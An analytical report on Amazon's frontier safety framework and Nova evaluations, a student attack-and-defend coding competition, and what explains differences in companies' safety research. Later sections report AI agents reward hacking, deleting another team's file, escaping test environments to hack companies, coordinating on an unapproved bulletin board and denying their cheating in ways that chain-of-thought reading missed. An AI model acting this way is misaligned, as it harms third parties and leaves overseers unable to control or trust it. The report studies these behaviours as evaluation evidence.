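In May 2024 Amazon endorsed a set of international commitments on advanced AI. Companies that signed agreed to set limits for severe risks and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those limits, AWSInsider (2024) reported. Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025, after METR had commented on it. The framework has three thresholds:

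- **Weapons:** the model could guide a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** the model could help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- **Automated AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

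For weapons and cyberattacks, the model's help must go beyond what people can get from existing tools, such as a search engine.

Amazon's testers first try to find the most a model can do, then check whether its safeguards work. If a model crosses a threshold, they report it to the head of the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before release. The framework is weaker than the commitment Amazon endorsed in 2024, because Amazon now promises only to hold back deployment and can keep developing the model.

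Amazon's thresholds are also high. A model could help an attacker a lot without enabling a complete beginner to build a weapon, and Amazon's framework has no lower level that would trigger a milder response, while Microsoft's has four levels. Amazon also has no threshold for loss of control, although a model that could automate AI research would make loss of control more likely.

### How Amazon tested Nova Premier

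In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon (2025) describe the company's tests of its most capable model at the time. In the weapons tests, Nova Premier answered multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry slightly better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, and improved more on practical tasks. On one test of correcting a mistake in a laboratory procedure, it scored 48%, compared with Nova Pro's 34%.

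An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then put 120 biology questions to Nova Premier and had three experts score each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions, partly avoided another 18%, and answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it definitely should not answer. Amazon reports this as a failure rate of 61%. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

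Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Amazon could therefore release the model under its framework, but the result suggests that the model's safeguards are weak. For comparison, Meta's framework suggests that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous biology requests, though Meta uses different questions.

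Amazon used 40 security puzzles to test whether Nova Premier could help with cyberattacks. The model showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but did no better at the puzzles. In one, it found a way to attack the target, but Amazon's content filters stopped it before it wrote the attack. The filters made the test a poor measure of the model's ability, and a criminal who got past them might get more help than the score suggests. Amazon's security staff also tried to use the model to write malware and find unknown vulnerabilities, and judged it safe enough to release.

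Amazon tested whether Nova Premier could automate AI research by giving it engineering tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark, such as repairing a damaged language model. METR rescored the model's work on six tasks and found every solution either broken or much worse than the reference solution. It concluded that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold, and that better prompts or a little extra training probably wouldn't change that.

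Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of Nova Premier worked together or competed on a research project. Other models checked for behaviour such as getting around safeguards or using tools unsafely, and flagged it in 56% of the simulations, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon attributes the increase to Nova Premier's more complex behaviour and says that none of it crossed a critical threshold. But the thresholds are based on what a model can do, so they are a poor way to judge whether it behaves badly.

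METR found no signs of sabotage or strategic deception in the simulation records. Because Amazon's filters had been running, METR recommended repeating some tests without them, in case they had hidden what the model could do.

Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release and said its external reviewers agreed, but their reported findings are narrower. METR assessed only automated AI research, and Nemesys based its conclusion on a limited, exploratory study.

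### The larger study of Nova 2.0 Lite

Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report the next round of tests in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The paper came out in January 2026, after the model's release, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, dates to 2 December 2025 or earlier. The table compares the two evaluations.

| | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
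|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology questions | 84% | 82% |
| Dangerous chemistry questions | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting laboratory procedures | 48% | 49% |
| Expert-level virology | 30% | 29% |
| Outside weapons study | 120 questions, scored by experts | Nearly 800 participants |
| Simulations with flagged behaviour | 56% | No figure |
| METR's view on automated AI research | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |

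Both models beat the average expert on the virology test, which xAI also named in its first draft framework. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, co-wrote the test. Amazon, like Meta, relies partly on tests from people who worry about catastrophe.

Nemesys ran a much larger weapons study this time. It found that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the overall threshold but gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded to this outside test by strengthening its filters and monitoring for related subjects, even though the model had not crossed the threshold. The paper doesn't report how much the model helped or whether the new safeguards eliminated that help.

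METR reviewed Amazon's tests rather than running its own, and based its assessment mainly on results that Amazon supplied. Amazon gave METR more information this time about whether the tests had brought out the model's full abilities. However, the new paper includes no figures from the simulations, which were the closest Amazon had come to studying misalignment. Repeating them would have shown whether the problem was getting worse.

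Amazon also publishes more general documents, such as combined technical reports and model cards for Nova Premier and the Nova 2 family. AWS publishes "service cards", in which it advises customers to test a model on their own material. Amazon explains how it classifies the risks of Nova models in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

### Students who attack and defend coding assistants

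Amazon sponsors a university competition on the security of AI that writes software. According to *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), five of the ten teams in the first year built coding assistants and the other five built bots to attack them. The attackers used conversations of several messages to try to trick the assistants into writing malicious or insecure code. Amazon gave the teams labelled data to help them improve between rounds. The teams building assistants started from a small coding model that Amazon built for the competition.

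A team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won the defending side in July 2025, and a team from Purdue University won the attacking side. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Purdue's team got past rival assistants' safeguards with prompts spread over several messages. A safeguard that checks each message separately could miss this kind of attack.

For the second year, Amazon's *Call for Proposals* said that defending teams would be ranked on how useful their assistants were as well as how secure, because the easiest way to make an assistant safe is to have it refuse almost everything. Attackers also had to simulate ordinary users with requests the assistants should help with. The teams worked on whole web applications. The final was planned for September 2026.

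Amazon gives competing teams computing power and access to Nova Forge, its service for building customised models. Xiangyu Zhang, a professor at Purdue, said his team could run experiments that would be difficult on an academic budget, according to the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* notes that each team in the second year must also publish a paper. Amazon is paying for outside safety research, although the work is mostly about security and closely tied to a product it sells.

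### How much of this would a narrow count include?

How much safety work Amazon appears to do depends heavily on the counting rules, as a small sample of three publications from July 2025 to January 2026 shows. Two are evaluations of Amazon's Nova models for extreme risks, and the third, a paper on its first university challenge, is about secure code. A count limited to work mainly about alignment would leave out all three.

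The sample covers only Amazon's work on Nova and the challenge, so it can't show what share of the company's safety papers concern extreme risks. The other papers on Amazon's research site may include many on privacy, robustness and content filtering, and perhaps some on alignment.

Even the two evaluations might not qualify for the narrow count, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities but excludes model cards. Amazon published both as papers but describes them as "system-card-style" disclosures, so a reviewer could count either two Amazon papers from this sample or none.

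Amazon may also have lost some of its capacity for this research. Its framework named the university challenge and the company's AGI laboratory in San Francisco as its two main investments in advanced safety research. According to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon has since shut its AGI Lab, apparently the same laboratory, and in July 2026 it began winding down most of the Nova models. Amazon moved resources to a new group, Frontier Model Research, led by Pieter Abbeel.

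### Why the indexes leave Amazon out

The Future of Life Institute's index chooses companies largely by how capable their models are, and Amazon's Nova was not among the leaders. This sensibly directs limited attention to the most dangerous models. But of the four companies in this report with few ties to effective altruism, the index covers only Meta and xAI, so it can't be used to judge whether such companies do less safety work in general.

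Adding Amazon to a group with Meta, xAI and Microsoft would make the group look better at testing. Amazon has published results from outside reviewers and a study with hundreds of participants, while xAI's latest framework doesn't give a numerical limit. Including Amazon would probably do little to narrow the gap with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in alignment research, and could lower the group's average because Amazon has published few alignment papers.

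Other trackers include Amazon. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* scores it on things like how openly it describes its training data. A company can do well on such measures without doing any research on extreme risks.

The case for leaving Amazon out weakened on 1 December 2026, when it released a model called Ergo. According to Amazon (2026), Ergo scored 70% on an independently run test of office work, ahead of models from three companies that the Future of Life Institute's index covers: Z.ai (62%), Mistral (58%) and Meta (50%, for an open version of Muse Spark). Ergo still trails the best closed models, scoring 65% on Amazon's private set of software tasks, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

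Anyone can download Ergo, as with Meta's Llama models, so Amazon can't rely on the filters and monitoring it used against Nova 2.0 Lite's radiological risk. Ergo's licence includes an acceptable-use policy (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*), but criminals can ignore it. Amazon's framework mentions training models to resist harmful retraining, which would matter far more for Ergo than for Nova.

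### Can Amazon rely on Anthropic's research?

Amazon's framework applies only to models that Amazon develops. When Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, its service for using many companies' models, Anthropic's framework governs the tests for dangerous abilities. Amazon is also adding OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to Bedrock, according to クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026). Cyberattacks are one of the three dangers in Amazon's framework, but it doesn't cover this model because OpenAI made it. AWS says some of Amazon's own AI services may also run on other companies' models.

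This can be a reasonable division of labour. Anthropic knows Claude better than Amazon does and can retrain it when something goes wrong, so it would be wasteful for Amazon to repeat all of Anthropic's research. A seller also has little time for long tests of its own because, according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, customers want new models as soon as possible after release.

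Amazon contributes security in return, and AWS says that Bedrock has special protection for model weights. Good protection against theft may reduce the risk of catastrophe more than many research papers do, but it isn't included in a count of publications.

Relying on Anthropic works much less well for Amazon's own models, because evidence that Claude is safe doesn't show that Nova or Ergo is. Amazon can use Anthropic's published methods, but its own staff have to apply them. For example, neither Nova evaluation reports a test of whether the model detected that it was being tested, though Anthropic and Meta have both studied this problem in their own models.

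Amazon's partnership with Anthropic may not be why it publishes so little on loss of control. Microsoft had agreed not to pursue artificial general intelligence while it depended on OpenAI, but there is no evidence that Amazon has a similar agreement with Anthropic. Amazon may have seen less need for this research because its models were weaker. If so, it should publish more as its models improve. If it builds models as capable as Claude and still leaves this research to Anthropic, reliance on its partner will be a more convincing explanation.

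## Whether effective-altruist ties explain the gap

In the Future of Life Institute's narrow count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI average 38 papers, while Meta and xAI average 4.5. The companies with closer ties to effective altruism published about eight times as many papers. But five companies are a very small sample, and the top three have more in common than those ties.

### Could the pattern be chance?

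If ties to effective altruism made no difference, the three companies with ties would still have the most papers one time in ten by chance, because there are ten ways to pick three companies from five and only one selects the top three. Researchers usually want a probability of one in 20 or lower before they take a pattern seriously.

With Microsoft and Amazon included, there are 35 ways to pick three companies, so the odds fall to one in 35. This assumes that both have fewer papers than OpenAI's 28. Nobody has counted their papers, but it is a reasonable guess, since AI Lab Watch gave Microsoft less than half of OpenAI's score for safety research and Amazon has published little on extreme risks.

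The calculation also treats the companies as unrelated, although Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If those two count as one case, two of the four cases have effective-altruist ties, and those two would both rank highest by chance one time in six.

The result depends even more on which companies count as tied to effective altruism. The table shows the effect of changing the labels for xAI, which had a sympathetic founder and adviser, and Google DeepMind, whose ties are much weaker than Anthropic's. The last column gives the chance that randomly assigned labels would produce a gap at least as large.

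| Companies labelled "tied" | Average papers, tied | Average papers, others | Odds by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 38 | 4.5 | 1 in 10 |
| The same three and xAI | 28.5 | 9 | 2 in 5 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI only | 37 | 16.3 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | 24.7 | 24.5 | 3 in 5 |

If xAI counts as having effective-altruist ties, a company with ties comes last. If Google DeepMind also counts as having none, the gap disappears. Counting only ties among research staff would restore the original split, because Google DeepMind has known effective altruists on its safety staff and xAI doesn't. That may well be the right definition, but it is much less convincing when someone chooses it after seeing the paper counts, because with only five companies, anyone who tries enough definitions will find one that fits.

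### How little location predicts

The six Western companies in the index average 20.5 papers and the three Chinese ones 1.3, but most of this gap comes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which wrote 114 of the 123 Western papers. The other Western companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 3. Their small lead over the Chinese companies comes from Meta's nine papers, since xAI and Mistral have none and Alibaba has four.

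The Future of Life Institute's overall grades also show no regional pattern. It gave a failing grade to one company from each region: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last, although the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety. Alibaba and Z.ai both got a D-, ahead of xAI.

The Institute may have missed some research published in Chinese. Being in the West may also have helped the top three companies, which can recruit from the same universities and training programmes, but so can Meta and xAI.

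### A founding mission

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI may publish more safety research because of their founders' motives. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding all three. Founders with that motive would hire safety researchers and also appeal to donors who shared their worry. The founders' motive, rather than effective altruists' money, would then explain the research.

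The order of events gives this some support. Demis Hassabis was warning Elon Musk about AI in 2012, when effective altruism was about a year old. OpenAI was more than a year old when it received its grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. OpenAI's charter also includes an unusual promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. Anthropic's history doesn't help separate the two explanations, because several of its founders were close to the movement before they started the company.

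xAI is a problem for this explanation too. In April 2023 it became a benefit corporation with the purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to the Future of Life Institute, it still described itself as one in court a year after giving up that status. A stated mission evidently isn't enough to produce research.

Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of their analysis. They thought it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of research topics, and they expected profit to matter more as the financial stakes grew. Google DeepMind still publishes heavily on extreme risks more than a decade after Google bought it, which suggests that a founding concern can last.

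### A position at the technical frontier

The three companies with the highest paper counts also led the field technically. Delaney and colleagues noted in 2024 that these companies had carried out the largest known training runs, were among the most cited in AI research and seemed to have the best chatbots. Anything these three share and Meta and xAI lack fits the paper counts as well as ties to effective altruism do.

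Being ahead technically could plausibly lead a company to do more safety research. The company with the most capable model encounters new dangers first, and outsiders may lack the access to study them. Meta began testing much more thoroughly once it had a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

But a lot of safety research doesn't require a leading model. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability methods without the largest models, which is why they think universities are well suited to this work. Interpretability made up 24% of the papers they found. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have models good enough for it.

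The timing doesn't fit well either. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and published two papers in the narrow count, while Google DeepMind, which was trying to catch up, published 13. Anthropic published Constitutional AI before it had released a chatbot. xAI's models were capable enough for the Future of Life Institute to include the company in its index, but xAI has published nothing on extreme risks.

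A company's lead in AI technology and its safety research may also share a cause. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason both to study its dangers and to try to build it first. The founders of all three leading companies held that belief early, when most of the technology industry did not.

### Size and business model

Company size doesn't explain the gap well, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are all far larger than Anthropic. Size may help explain how Google DeepMind can publish so much safety research while also working on many other subjects, but it can't explain why Meta doesn't publish as much.

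What a company sells may matter more, though it seems to explain the kind of safety research a company does better than how much it publishes on extreme risks. Delaney and colleagues argue that a good reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that need to trust its models. Microsoft and Amazon also depend on business customers, but those customers worry about hackers and leaked data, and the two companies' safety work reflects this. Strauss and colleagues see the same influence in Google DeepMind's research on privacy and security, which supports Google's cloud business. However, Meta and Google publish very different amounts even though both make most of their money from advertising.

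Anthropic and OpenAI are becoming more commercial. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's openings in early March 2026, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. Research roles made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

The number of safety papers hasn't fallen so far, which suggests that sales aren't crowding out safety research. Anthropic published eight papers in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 19 a year, which is almost the same as its 20 in 2025. OpenAI's rate has risen. Papers can take many months to write, though, so a fall could still come. Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire rather than who already works there, and many of the research jobs are probably about making models more capable.

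### Where researchers choose to work

Paper counts may mostly reflect where good safety researchers want to work. The company provides salaries, computing power and access to models, but the researchers have the ideas and write the papers. They also prefer to join colleagues who do similar work, so a company that starts with a few good researchers can attract others more easily. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits this explanation, as would any difficulty xAI has in hiring now.

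Effective altruists could have mattered a great deal at first, by forming the early research groups, and much less later. OpenAI kept publishing after most of its known effective altruists had left, as one would expect if a research group can outlast its founders.

This also means the gap between companies exaggerates the movement's effect on the total amount of research. Suppose a researcher who writes two papers a year joins Anthropic instead of Meta. Anthropic gains two papers and Meta loses two, so the gap grows by four, but the total stays the same. Effective altruism may have created new researchers by paying for their training, but a comparison between employers can't distinguish them from people who would have done the work somewhere else.

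However, xAI seems to have created very few safety jobs for researchers to take. Companies also don't depend on effective altruism for recruits. Strauss and colleagues observe that academics constantly move between universities and company laboratories, and most safety papers at the main conferences come from people with no known link to the field's established organisations. Meta and Microsoft could have hired many of these people.

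### What pledges and laws changed

Safety frameworks have a clearer history than research papers. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all published one in February 2025, when governments held a follow-up summit in Paris, though xAI's was a draft.

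The companies with closer ties to effective altruism therefore acted first, and the other four waited until they had made a public promise. The pledge and its deadline explain the timing much better than the very unlikely possibility that all four independently became worried about catastrophe in the same month.

The four companies' frameworks weren't uniformly weaker. In its December 2025 comparison of twelve companies, METR found that Meta and Microsoft, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had set conditions for halting a model's development, while Amazon and xAI had not. All of these companies except xAI also said they would try to measure a model's full capabilities when testing it.

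Companies that pledge to publish a safety framework don't always do so. Twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025, but only twelve companies had published a framework. Mistral signed and still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Laws have since made some of these promises compulsory. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, explain any major change within 30 days, and give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. But a company can adopt a rule's language without becoming much more precise, as xAI did with its "risk tiers".

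*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Three bills in Congress would create a regulator that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. If these measures succeed, companies' testing should become more alike, whatever their ties to effective altruism.

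Pledges and laws explain the research gap much less well. None of them requires original research, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 22 papers in 2023, before the Seoul summit and California's law. Meta published five in 2024, the year it signed the pledge, but only one in 2025.

Effective altruism may still have indirectly influenced the companies with few ties to it. People who feared catastrophe developed the first frameworks, governments took up the idea, and Microsoft and Amazon then adopted it. That influence would make the companies more similar, so comparing them would not reveal it.

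### Who does the counting

Most people who count safety papers share the worry that motivates the research. The Future of Life Institute's count grew out of Zach Stein-Perlman's list, which drew on Delaney's, so a bias in Delaney's could have carried over into the other two.

Delaney and colleagues based their categories partly on earlier research agendas. Their main sources included documents by Open Philanthropy, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, and Dario Amodei and co-authors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, co-wrote another. A definition of safety research drawn from these people's work will suit companies that employed them or their colleagues. It could undervalue security research at Microsoft, for example, even when that research would help contain a dangerous model.

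Graders can have this kind of bias without favouring a particular company. The Institute chose graders without conflicts of interest, and they were strict with every company, giving Anthropic no higher than a C+ overall. But they could still have been looking for the kind of research that Anthropic does.

The count by Strauss and colleagues is a useful check because they come from outside the effective-altruist community. They work on the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, with money from the Sloan, Omidyar and McGovern philanthropies, and they think AI companies neglect the harm their products already do. But their count is not completely independent, because they reused some of Delaney's data.

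They blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology (the belief that existential risk matters above all else) for what companies choose to study. They argue that alignment research and model testing grew out of a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely but catastrophic events, and that this philosophy spread through the companies and then into universities, including Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Russell is also one of the Future of Life Institute's graders.

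Critics of this research also trace it to concern about catastrophe, which is significant because they have no reason to flatter effective altruists. But they support the claim mainly with a history of ideas, and they don't test whether companies with more believers published more. Existential-risk thinking is also broader than effective altruism. The critics say OpenAI moved away from studying how people use its products and towards existential risks and profitable uses. If so, the company's interest in catastrophe grew while many of its known effective altruists were leaving.

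Bias could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Meta would need 19 more papers to equal OpenAI's total, and a definition of safety research broad enough to add that many would also add papers to OpenAI's total. Bias is an even weaker explanation for xAI, which has published so little safety research of any kind that a broader definition would hardly raise its total.

### Do companies that publish more have safer models?

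A company could publish many papers and still release models that behave badly. The Future of Life Institute grades companies separately on "current harms", which covers test results, real incidents and military use. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D- and xAI an F. These grades broadly match the paper counts, but Z.ai, which has no papers, got a C-, well above Meta.

Newer tests measure model behaviour directly. On 1 December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios, and each model attempts every variant five times.

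The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that Faisal reports, and adds each company's total in the narrow count.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating | Company's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 40 |
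| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 40 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 40 |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have at some point had the strongest ties to effective altruism, made the seven models that cheated least, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Grok did very badly, but the worst model came from Google DeepMind, which has 40 papers. That model cheated nearly eight times as often as the company's Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Such large differences between one company's models suggest that how it trained each model matters more than how much research it has published.

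The exact order of the best models means little, because the margin of error is wide. For Claude Opus 5.5 it runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, Faisal reports. It would also be useful for another organisation to repeat the test, since Gray Swan, which pays for its public tests itself, sells private ones to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The ranking also depends on what is being tested. Google's newest models, for example, were among the best at resisting prompt injection.

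Anthropic's models cheated less often than OpenAI's in a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave five models from the two companies a series of hacking puzzles and counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules or went beyond the task, for example by looking up the answer online or attacking a system that wasn't the target. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 attempts, or 14.1%, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. The other two OpenAI models cheated in 12.6% and 11.4% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

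*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading their chains of thought didn't reveal every case. OpenAI has published some of the best research on this kind of monitoring, but its models' reasoning still doesn't always reveal cheating. The institute that tested the models thought that cheating depended heavily on a company's training techniques, not just on how capable the model was.

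Some models have also done damage outside their tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

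Meta had a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have closer ties to effective altruism, have therefore all had such an incident, as has at least one company with few ties.

These incidents show that a company can lead the world in publishing safety research and still fail to contain its own models during a test. They don't show that the research is useless, because nobody knows how the models would have behaved without it. The number of known incidents is also an unreliable way to rank companies, because a company that gives capable models difficult hacking tests, watches them closely and reports what goes wrong will have more incidents on record than one that hardly tests its models.
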